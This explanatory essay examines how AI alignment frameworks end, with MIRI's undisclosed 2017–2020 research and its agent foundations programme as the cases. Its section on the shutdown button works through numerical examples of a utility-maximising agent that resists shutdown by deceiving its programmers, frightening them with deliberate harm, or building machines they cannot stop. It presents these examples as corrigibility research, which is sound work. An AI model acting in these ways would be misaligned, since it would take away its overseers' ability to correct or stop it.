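# How AI alignment frameworks end: pivots, departures and evidence

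## How research frameworks end

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the American psychologist Paul Meehl observed that theories in the "soft" parts of psychology, such as personality and social psychology, seldom come to a clear end. In the developed sciences, he wrote, researchers either build a theory into the body of tested knowledge or abandon it when the facts go against it. In soft psychology, researchers start out enthusiastic about a theory, negative and unrepeatable results pile up, its supporters make excuses for them, and people eventually lose interest and move on without having confirmed or refuted it.

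Frameworks in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, may end the same way. A framework here is a set of connected claims about how AI systems or values work, along with the research questions that follow from them. Several lost their main proponents before anyone showed them to be false. These frameworks may have faded in Meehl's sense, or researchers may have learned something that counted against them, decided that the work was too slow, or run out of money. Outsiders can't easily distinguish these cases, because in each one people stop publishing.

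Meehl's own examples show the difficulty. When he was a student, around 1940, psychology journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", a concept that was supposed to explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s some textbooks did not have the phrase in the index, though no decisive result had intervened. His more recent example was "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals do. A reviewer named Cartwright went through 196 papers from the 1960s and concluded in 1973 that the findings cast serious doubt on the claim itself. Meehl still counted both as theories that faded, because after ten years of work on risky shift nobody could say how groups in real life compare with individuals. The two endings differ, however, because Cartwright wrote down a conclusion about risky shift.

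In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) still held, as he had in 1978, that experimenters lose interest in a theory rather than deliberately discard it as false. He blamed this partly on the subject matter (his 1978 paper lists twenty things that make human beings hard to study) and partly on the way psychologists test theories.

### What a failed prediction shows

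In the simplest picture of a scientific test, a theory T implies an observation O. If O does not occur, T is false. Meehl's objection is that no interesting theory implies an observation by itself. His scheme in the 1978 paper is

(T · A · C) → O

where the dots mean "and". A stands for the auxiliary assumptions, the extra premises that connect the theory to something observable, and C for the conditions, meaning that the experimenters did what they say they did. If O fails to occur, logic tells us only that T, A and C are not all true. It does not tell us which one to blame.

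Meehl's 1990 paper has a good example. A psychologist has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. She creates stress by telling some students that they have failed an exam, and she measures their need for company by scoring stories they make up about pictures. The theory predicts a certain difference between the groups, but it does not appear. The theory may be wrong. But the stories may be a poor measure of the need for company, or the bad news may not have made the students anxious. The prediction also assumes that nothing else interferes, an assumption Meehl lists separately as *ceteris paribus*. A top student may get angry at whoever marked the exam, and the anger could change his stories in a way that hides the effect, while a weak student may not care about failing. Meehl thought such assumptions about as doubtful as the theory under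 test.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this weakens a test. Suppose the psychologist gives her theory a 50% chance of being true and each of the three assumptions an 80% chance, independently. All three assumptions are true with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so at least one is false with probability 0.488. Suppose the prediction must succeed if the theory and all three assumptions are true, and otherwise has a 50% chance of succeeding. The probability that the theory is true and the prediction fails is 0.5 × 0.488 × 0.5, or 0.122. The probability that the theory is false and the prediction fails is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. After a failure, the probability she gives her theory should therefore fall from 50% to 0.122 / (0.122 + 0.25), or about 33%.

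That drop is real, but it is unlikely to make anybody publish a retraction. If the assumptions had been certain, the same failure would have reduced the theory's probability to zero. A second failure, in a different experiment with new but equally reliable assumptions, would reduce it to about 19%. Several tests that rest on different assumptions can therefore settle a good deal, even though one such test settles little.

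Many alignment theories concern AI systems more capable than any that existed when the theories appeared, but experiments have to use existing systems. Treating their results as evidence about such a theory requires the auxiliary assumption that the systems tested are like the more capable ones in the relevant respect. A proponent of the theory can always question that assumption, and sometimes has good reason to.

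Predictions that could hardly fail are as much of a problem as failed ones. Meehl illustrated this in 1978 with a theory of the weather. If the theory predicts only that it will rain at some time next April, nobody will be impressed when it does. If it gives the right number of rainy days, people may put it down to luck. If it names the days and comes close on the inches of rain for each, they will start to take it seriously. Most predictions in soft psychology are as vague as the first: one group will score higher than another by some unspecified amount. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) returned to an odd consequence that Meehl had pointed out in 1967. Better data make the test harder to pass in physics, where a theory predicts a number, but often make it easier in psychology, because almost any two things differ a little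 and a large enough study will detect the difference. Gelman thinks human behaviour is too complicated for psychologists to imitate physics, and recommends building imperfect models and replacing them as they fail.

Some of a framework's predictions could fail more easily than others. "Training will shape what the system does" is so likely to be true anyway that it barely tests the framework.

### When scientists keep a refuted theory

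The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory after a prediction fails. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he distinguished refutation, a conflict between a theory and an observation, from rejection, the decision to drop the theory. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravitation, but in Lakatos's account only Einstein's theory led them to reject Newton's.

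Lakatos described science in terms of research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers change something in the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer keeps Newton's theory, proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on the first one, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust hides the small planet, and sends up a satellite to check. When the satellite finds no dust, he questions the theory behind its instruments.

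Lakatos offered this apparent stubbornness as a picture of good science, because each step makes a new claim that somebody can check. Following Lakatos, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* defines a programme as progressive if each new version predicts facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters, he said, explained each surprise only after it had happened.

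The definition does not include a rule for when to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, so nobody can be sure that the right moment to leave has come. According to the encyclopedia, it is also unclear whether Lakatos wanted scientists to keep a bad programme until they had a better one.

*Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) recommends that scientists defend a theory against failed predictions only if it already has "money in the bank". A theory earns this credit by predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" without it. Near misses also count if the prediction was precise. A young framework will usually have little credit. By this standard, its founders may reasonably drop it after an early disappointment that an established theory would survive, and outsiders should not treat their leaving as strong evidence against it.

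Lakatos also discusses people who leave a research programme, and gives an example of a theory that came back after its supposed refutation. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, which Prout blamed on impure samples, so his followers worked to purify elements and made real advances in doing so. In 1860 Stas, one of the chemists in this programme, concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. Marignac immediately replied that Stas's measurements were excellent but that imperfect methods might still account for the discrepancies. In 1886 Crookes reported that quite a few eminent chemists still saw some truth in the idea.

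Stas had evidence and said what he thought it meant, but Lakatos says he had also become tired. The evidence and the tiredness may both have contributed to his stopping, and a historian who knew only that he stopped could not tell these reasons apart. His case also shows that a verdict on a theory is one person's judgment at a particular time. Other chemists can keep working on a theory after one rejects it, and the one who rejects it can be wrong.

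### Working on a theory without believing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which helps explain why researchers may leave a framework that hasn't been refuted. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, for instance by relying on it when designing an experiment, and pursuing it means working on it. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) sets out Laudan's standard for each. Acceptance depends on how many problems a theory has solved, and how important they are, compared with its rivals, while pursuit depends on how quickly the theory is solving problems now.

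Suppose an older line of research has solved forty problems and solves one more each year, while a newer line has solved five and solves four a year, and the problems are equally important. On Laudan's account, a scientist would accept the older theory but work on the newer one. Whitt (2023) recounts in *Theory Pursuit*, an article first published in 1990, that numerous nineteenth-century chemists likewise spent their careers developing Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it.

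A researcher can also stop working on a framework while still believing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare choosing what to pursue to making an investment, which depends on what might be learned, how likely that is, and what resources it will take. Any of these can change while the evidence for the theory stays the same. A neighbouring field may produce a method that needs fewer resources, or a hoped-for proof may turn out to need ten more years. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, argues that when scientists choose different research programmes, many of their disagreements are about which theory will be best later or which one addresses the most important questions. Outsiders often assume that the scientists disagree about which theory is doing best now.

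This gives fading a more respectable explanation than the one Meehl had in mind, and it matters especially in alignment, where many researchers think there is little time before AI systems become very capable. Someone who expects ten years will reasonably drop a line of work that needs thirty. But it is also easier to write that a programme was too slow than to admit being wrong, and a programme can be slow because its central claim is false. Slowness by itself is evidence about what another year of work would yield, and a further argument is needed to connect it to the truth of the theory.

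### Outcomes, reasons and questions

Four terms describe what can happen to a framework.

- Rejected on evidence: a proponent states that a result or an argument showed the framework, or one of its central claims, to be wrong.
- Set aside: the proponents stop working on it without saying that it is false.
- Absorbed: its claims live on in later work, often under another name and in the hands of other people.
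- Still pursued: people continue to work on it as a framework, whoever they are and whatever they believe about it.

The terms can overlap. A framework's founders may set it aside while other people absorb its best idea and a few enthusiasts continue with the original. "Rejected on evidence" is deliberately narrow and requires a statement from a proponent, so even good criticism from opponents is not enough. The term does not mean that the proponent was right.

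People may stop working on a framework because the theory came to look false, because the work came to look too slow, or because researchers left or funding ended. Founders often give more than one of these reasons, and sometimes give none. When they give none, their silence is hard to interpret without some idea of how often founders in other sciences retract anything.

To get from a framework's history to one of these descriptions, it helps to put the same four questions to every case:

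1. Was there a prediction that could fail?
2. Was it tested?
3. Did a proponent say in writing what the result meant?
4. Did the work change as a result?

A framework that gets no further than the first question offered nothing to refute, so its end can only be a judgement about whether to keep pursuing it. If a test took place but no proponent ever interpreted the result, that is a pure case of the fading Meehl described. The fourth question is there because people can announce a lesson and carry on as before, or change course first and give the reason afterwards.

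Some alignment frameworks are mathematical and make predictions only in a broad sense, such as that a certain kind of theorem is provable or that a formal definition will capture what people mean by a goal. These predictions can also fail, though less publicly than when astronomers look for a predicted planet and don't find it.

### Some terms from machine learning

Most of the cases involve neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means changing its weights little by little so that its outputs score better on some measure.

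A language model is a network that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. (They minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.) The resulting model can continue a recipe, a legal contract or a family quarrel, but it has no settled role as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions well.

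In reinforcement learning, a system acts, some procedure gives the outcome a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. For a language model, the action is usually a piece of text, and the reward often comes from a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Designers choose the reward, but one of the oldest disputes in alignment is whether the system comes to want the reward, what the designers meant by it, or something else.

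Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with each input. In a language model, each layer produces a long list of activations for each token. Researchers can record these lists and look for patterns, or alter the numbers partway through the computation and see how the output changes.

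Two of the cases come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It was founded in 2000 and is one of the oldest organisations in the field. From 2013 it pursued agent foundations, mathematical research on reasoning, decisions and goals in idealised agents. It later added a second line of research and kept most of it private, so even the first of the four questions is hard for outsiders to answer.

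## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's undisclosed research, 2017–2020

MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new work became MIRI's largest project, and three years later its leaders reported that it had largely failed. They kept the technical details private throughout, so outsiders have only the leaders' descriptions, which are mostly about what the researchers hoped for and how the work felt to them.

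*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), gives the fullest account of the research. Soares credited the ideas to himself, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

### What MIRI was looking for

One aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Optimization here means searching through many possibilities for one that scores well. The standard method in modern AI is gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight during training. It works on a wide range of tasks, but the people who run it do not learn how the finished network works.

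Soares worried about what such a process might produce, and compared it to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced brains that pursue things that merely tended to accompany reproduction, and people now use birth control. Developers might likewise train a very capable system to do one thing and get one with a different internal goal. MIRI wanted a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent whose products people could understand and direct. The method did not have to be efficient, and Soares wrote that the algorithms under study would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon.

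MIRI also hoped to find "parts of cognition that can be very transparent as cognition". Soares did not define the phrase, but he said he did not want to return to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write rules about symbols such as "cat" by hand. He also did not want to lose all contact with subsymbolic processing, the kind found in neural networks, where a single number usually has no meaning that a person could name. Presumably someone inspecting a transparent system could follow its reasoning as well as its arithmetic.

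The remaining theme was experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any previously put into software. Soares did not list the problems. Elsewhere in the update, he said successful work might help with the question of whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that gives each part of a program a precise type, such as "takes a number and returns a list". Haskell's type checker rejects a program if its parts don't fit together. Soares told potential recruits that they would have clear signs of progress, such as whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had proved a theorem. Such checks catch muddled definitions and invalid steps, but they can't show that a well-formed definition is useful for aligning AI.

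MIRI called the progress it wanted "deconfusion", which for Soares meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he had resolved the puzzle by learning concepts that mathematicians had developed since 1700. He believed that everyone, including himself, was still similarly confused about words like "optimization" and "aiming". He also conceded that, for the time being, MIRI would have to show it was becoming less confused mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

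### The case for secrecy

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Computer scientists normally post their papers online. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

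Soares's main safety worry was that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI should publish its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity so that users know how large the rounding error could be. The bounds make calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although it cannot classify images by itself. Soares thought it very hard to predict which of the two a new insight would resemble, since its consequences might take years to appear.

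Soares also thought this worry was already slowing the researchers down, because they shied away from ideas they might later have to hide. Participants in MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, reported that they could think more freely there. Explaining half-finished ideas also takes time. He compared MIRI's thinking at the time to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into a few equations.

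This case is reasonable, since a small group with an unusual idea can spend years defending it to people who do not share its assumptions, and MIRI had some experience of that. But the evidence that secrecy would speed up the work was thin. Researchers reported that they were thinking more or less freely, which does not show that they were making progress. The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to leave his research agenda public.

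Soares wrote that he expected nondisclosure to make recruiting harder, reduce feedback from scientists elsewhere, and leave donors unable to tell whether the work deserved their money. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) later reported that some donors felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give. Even finished results could take time to be published. Soares wrote that he had solved the original version of "tiling agents", a problem about how an AI system could trust the successors it builds, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI listed the paper as forthcoming in its 2018 fundraising post.

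He also noted that other people might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew, but he did not discuss the downsides of secrecy if the research failed.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In November 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. A year later, MIRI had almost twenty research staff and was spending about $6 million a year. In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2019) quoted him as saying that progress was slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. For example, he said he had noticed that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time repairing his own concepts, but he expected exciting results on the central problems "reasonably soon".

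By then the researchers felt they were making progress but did not have results to match. The feeling could still have been right, because people often clarify their concepts before they prove anything important. But a researcher can also become less and less confused about ideas that will never work. Outsiders might have had some idea which was happening if they had been able to see the three problems and the order theory.

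In MIRI's strategy update of December 2020 (MIRI, 2020), Soares said that the part of the undisclosed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". This project was an attempt to develop practical foundations for "alignable AI", meaning AI that developers could aim at a task of their choosing, without relying on gradient descent. He explained that he meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. He did not report a failed experiment or a disproved theorem.

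He then wrote that he did not know why the project had failed, and that the cause might have been "implementation failures on our part", the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory.

These possibilities fit Meehl's scheme well. If the theory was flawed, T was false. If the implementation was poor, the researchers had not carried out the work as the theory required, so C, the conditions, would have failed. If the difficulty of the domain was the problem, the theory could be right and still take a small team thirty years to develop. The false premise would then be the auxiliary assumption that a group of MIRI's size could get results in a few years. After three years, the person best placed to judge could not tell which of these explanations was right.

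Soares gave the slow pace of the work as part of the reason for losing hope. He thought the field had a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. He argued that researchers should give up a project if it is moving too slowly to matter by then, and look for one that might. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong. But a rescue attempt would take time away from looking for something better. The case illustrates the distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it, although "some hope" is much weaker than acceptance.

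In MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), staff attributed the decision to less concrete progress than they had expected. A shortage of money does not explain it, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans before asking donors for more.

### Putting the four questions to the case

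Soares's forecasts about the research turned out badly, but they were about its pace. The claim behind the research was harder to test. It was roughly that there are foundations for optimization as general as gradient descent and much easier to align, and that MIRI could find them in time. Finding such foundations would confirm that they exist, but how much a failed search counts against their existence depends on how good the search was.

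Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that such foundations exist, and 40% likely that three years of work would find them if they do. After three years without success, she should lower the 50% to about 38%. If she had given the search a 90% chance of success, she should lower it to about 9%. How far MIRI's failure counts against the idea depends on how thorough the search was, and only people who saw the work can judge that.

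MIRI may have tested the claim. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions, so they probably ran many small tests. According to the 2020 update, MIRI had moved most of its operations out of the city during the pandemic, and staff felt that their research had sped up, that they were putting more effort into experiments on the most important questions, and that they were changing direction more often as a result. MIRI named the move away from the 2017 research as the biggest of these changes. An experiment may therefore have contributed to that decision, but MIRI did not say which one.

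About a year after predicting exciting results, Soares said in writing what he thought the outcome meant, and he used the word "failed". The work changed at the same time. In the terms used here, MIRI set the framework aside. Soares's announcement makes this different from the fading that Meehl complained about. MIRI also did not reject the framework on evidence, because a flaw in the theory was only one of the explanations Soares was considering.

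Secrecy made it much harder for anyone to get further than that. Marignac could dispute Stas's verdict on Prout's idea because he knew what the measurements were, but nobody outside MIRI knew enough about its work to dispute Soares's verdict in the same way. If another team had succeeded with the idea, this would have suggested that MIRI had executed it badly, whereas if several teams had got stuck in the same place, this would have suggested a problem with the theory. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. Someone with a similar idea today can learn that a capable group once spent three years on something like it, but not what to do differently.

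One of Soares's reasons for silence weakened as AGI seemed nearer. In 2018 he wrote that the danger of helping AI developers mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's insights would have less time to influence them. In 2020 he lost hope partly because AGI might come before the project could succeed. He was not being inconsistent, since he had also said in 2018 that he would not adopt a policy that was safe only if AGI was near, and some of his colleagues were still trying to rescue the work. But MIRI could perhaps have described the failure without revealing the method, for instance by saying whether the algorithms had been too weak, too opaque or never finished.

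### What happened afterwards

Some of the project's staff left MIRI, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different experiments. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who had joined in 2018, later became head of software at Groq, which makes AI chips. MIRI (2024) reported that it continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, before prioritizing policy and communications. It described the 2017–2020 work as "engineering-heavy", which adds little to what Soares had written in 2018.

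In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say what class of project they were, how many hours had gone into them and whether they were still active. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, replied that people overestimate how much MIRI withholds for safety reasons. The main reason it does not publish full lists of its projects, he wrote, is that it wants the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one. He also mentioned a large and speculative "research push of 2020/2021", which he thought had been "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced "(essentially) nothing". His dates do not quite match the 2017–2020 research, so he may have had a later effort in mind. If he did mean the work that began in 2017, he defended the decision to try it but did not say which of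 Soares's three explanations was correct.

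## Agent foundations and MIRI's turn to policy

While much of MIRI's effort went into its undisclosed research, a smaller team continued working on agent foundations. The programme's best-known results are public, so outsiders can check the proofs and debate their value. MIRI parted with the team in 2024, citing a lack of time, and did not announce that the theory had turned out to be wrong.

MIRI staff said they aimed to understand the components of agency, such as reasoning, planning and self-modelling, rather than to build an agent with open-ended goals. They wanted to know how an agent can reason about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, make decisions while being part of the world it is reasoning about, and trust a mind more capable than its own. They were betting, roughly, that anyone confused about these problems in the simplest idealised cases would also be confused about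 them in a real AI system, where the mistakes would be harder to see.

### Prices for unproved theorems

Probability theory can handle uncertainty about a coin that nobody has looked at, but it does much worse with uncertainty about a mathematical fact that nobody has calculated. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. A rule of probability theory is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. No mathematician or computer can do that, and probability theory has no rule for what to believe before the calculation is done.

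Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a slow but reliable source of proofs. By day *n*, for example, it might have proved every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A reasoner has to give sensible probabilities to statements before their proofs appear. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner thinks a conjecture is 70% likely to be true, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 70 cents.

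A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that a computer can work out in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, judged each day by the outcomes that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

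This demand is stronger than it looks. Suppose the price of some conjecture keeps falling below 40 cents and climbing back above 60. A trader can buy one share whenever the price is low and sell it when the price recovers, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than the price of one share. Its profits would grow without limit, so prices that meet the criterion can't keep swinging like this and must eventually settle. A trader that bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand would not count as exploiting the market, because its possible losses would have no limit. Similarly, suppose the reasoner charges 30 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", for one large *n* after another. If nobody has a quick way to predict the digits, a trader who sells those shares has to pay out about one time in ten and makes about 20 cents a share on average, so the price has to move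 towards 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day the program combines a growing list of traders into one, giving less weight to those further down the list and keeping each within its budget. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must, by definition, change continuously with prices.

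Many other properties follow from the same criterion. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check the individual cases. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), also lists the reasoner's strong trust in its own reasoning process. That property particularly interested MIRI because an AI system that rewrites itself has to rely on the judgement of its later versions.

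The theorem leaves out nearly everything an engineer would ask about. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it has no way to decide which questions to work on, and its guarantees concern the long run. They also proved that no logical inductor can come with a general timetable for how quickly its prices converge. If a program could give, for every provable statement, the days after which its price would stay above 99 cents, 99.9 cents, and so on, anyone could find out whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking the statement's price against these deadlines. The search would find a proof if one exists, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. This would decide every question of provability, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

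### The shutdown button

An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest average. Such an agent usually has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then achieve less of its goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it even though it has a reason to resist. The paper studies a deliberately simple case in which the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again.

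The programmers start with two utility functions, *N* for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and *S*, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function that does the following:

- It makes the agent shut down if they press the button.
- It gives the agent no reason to stop them from pressing it.
- It gives the agent no reason to press it or get them to press it.
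- It makes the agent build only subsystems and successors that also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue *N*.

The obvious design, which uses *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to manipulate the programmers. Suppose, for illustration, that normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. Letting them decide is worth 6 on average. Tricking them into leaving the button alone is worth 9, after subtracting 1 for the trick itself, so the agent tricks them. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 20, letting them decide is worth 15 and getting them to press the button is worth 20, so the agent has a reason to alarm them, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

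The two values therefore have to match, and they have to keep matching as the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, adds a correction to *S* that depends on the agent's first action *a*:

correction(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed, *a*] − E[*S* | pressed, *a*]

E means the average the agent expects. In the example, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, which makes shutting down worth 10 as well. The trick still lowers the agent's utility by 1 and no longer brings any gain, so the agent leaves the programmers alone.

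Soares and colleagues then found two ways for this to fail. In one, the agent must write software for the heavy machinery it will use in a construction project. Suppose that making the machines obey the shutdown button would reduce the value of its work by 0.01, and that leaving them uncontrolled would make a shutdown disastrous, worth −1,000 according to *S*. If the agent leaves them uncontrolled, the correction rises from 8 to 1,010 to make up for the disaster, and the agent still expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. With the safer software it expects 9.99, so it leaves the machines uncontrolled.

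In the other, *N* gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, which is worth 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 when the button was pressed too. The agent therefore builds the arm, behaving as though arranging to be shut down after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Soares and colleagues pointed out that if an agent couldn't reach its own button, it might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck so that somebody else would press it.

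Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable by changing how the agent reasons about the consequences of its choices. The machinery problem looked worse to them, because an agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of *N* until somebody presses the button can't also give up some *N* to remain easy to shut down. Armstrong's own version avoided that problem but made the agent act as if it had false beliefs. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem remained "wide-open", and that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation altogether.

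### What could have counted against the programme

Unlike the theories in Meehl's soft psychology, some proposals in agent foundations ended quickly and for clear reasons. Utility indifference fell short in the same paper that presented it as a candidate solution. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in 2013, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no computer program could even approximate it.

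Even here, the cause of a failure is sometimes unclear. The heavy machinery example shows that utility indifference does not meet all five requirements, but Soares and colleagues were not sure they had the requirements right. They asked how much effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. An agent willing to spend any amount might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still switch itself off. The list of requirements therefore works much like one of Meehl's auxiliary assumptions.

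Soares and colleagues also considered corrigibility so important that failure to produce it would be "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". This would have been a demanding test for their own field, but they set no date for it. A proof that no agent in some broad class can meet sensible requirements would count against trying to build safe agents of that class, but not against agent foundations, because the field's researchers would be the ones proving it.

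The programme's central claim was that a mathematical understanding of idealised agents would help people align real AI systems. No theorem can refute that claim. The evidence against it would have to be something like twenty years of good theorems that never influenced a design, or the discovery that capable AI systems are safe or dangerous for reasons the theory does not cover, and people could argue about either for a long time. Many parts of the programme could fail, but the central claim was almost impossible to test within a few years.

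### A judgement about time

When Soares wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's undisclosed research had largely failed, at least one reader thought MIRI was giving up on agent foundations too. A MIRI employee corrected this, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017 and was still pursuing agent foundations. The programme continued to receive small-scale support in 2021 and 2022 while MIRI's leaders looked for a better overall plan.

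By the time of MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its leaders thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away; the mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of them expected. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. MIRI therefore prioritized seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and explaining publicly why one was needed. It kept some alignment research but had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed unless policy provided more time.

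One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update. They expected research to be MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted it to draw on agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that it was parting with the agent foundations team, citing pessimism about getting results from such research "within the relevant timeframes". Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money but kept MIRI as its legal and financial home, before deciding to separate completely.

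Taken literally, MIRI's reason is that AGI would arrive before the research was done. If that was the programme's only problem, an organisation campaigning for a halt should want the work ready for when the halt begins. A reader made nearly this objection when the news came out, arguing that a pause is useful because of what people do with the extra time and asking why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on the problems that will still need solving.

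A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He thought it was good for the world that the work existed.

His reply suggests that the deadline was not the whole explanation. Other alignment research faced the same deadline, and MIRI still considered some of it worth funding, so the leaders must have had another reason to rank agent foundations lower. Perhaps they thought it was slower than the alternatives, too far removed from the way companies build AI, or less likely to be right. The employee did not say which, and only the last would be a judgement about whether the theory is true. Soares had been willing to write that the 2017 research had "largely failed", but neither he nor the other leaders wrote anything similar about agent foundations. This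 is evidence that they saw it differently, but it is weak, partly because they had little to gain from being blunt about colleagues who were losing their jobs.

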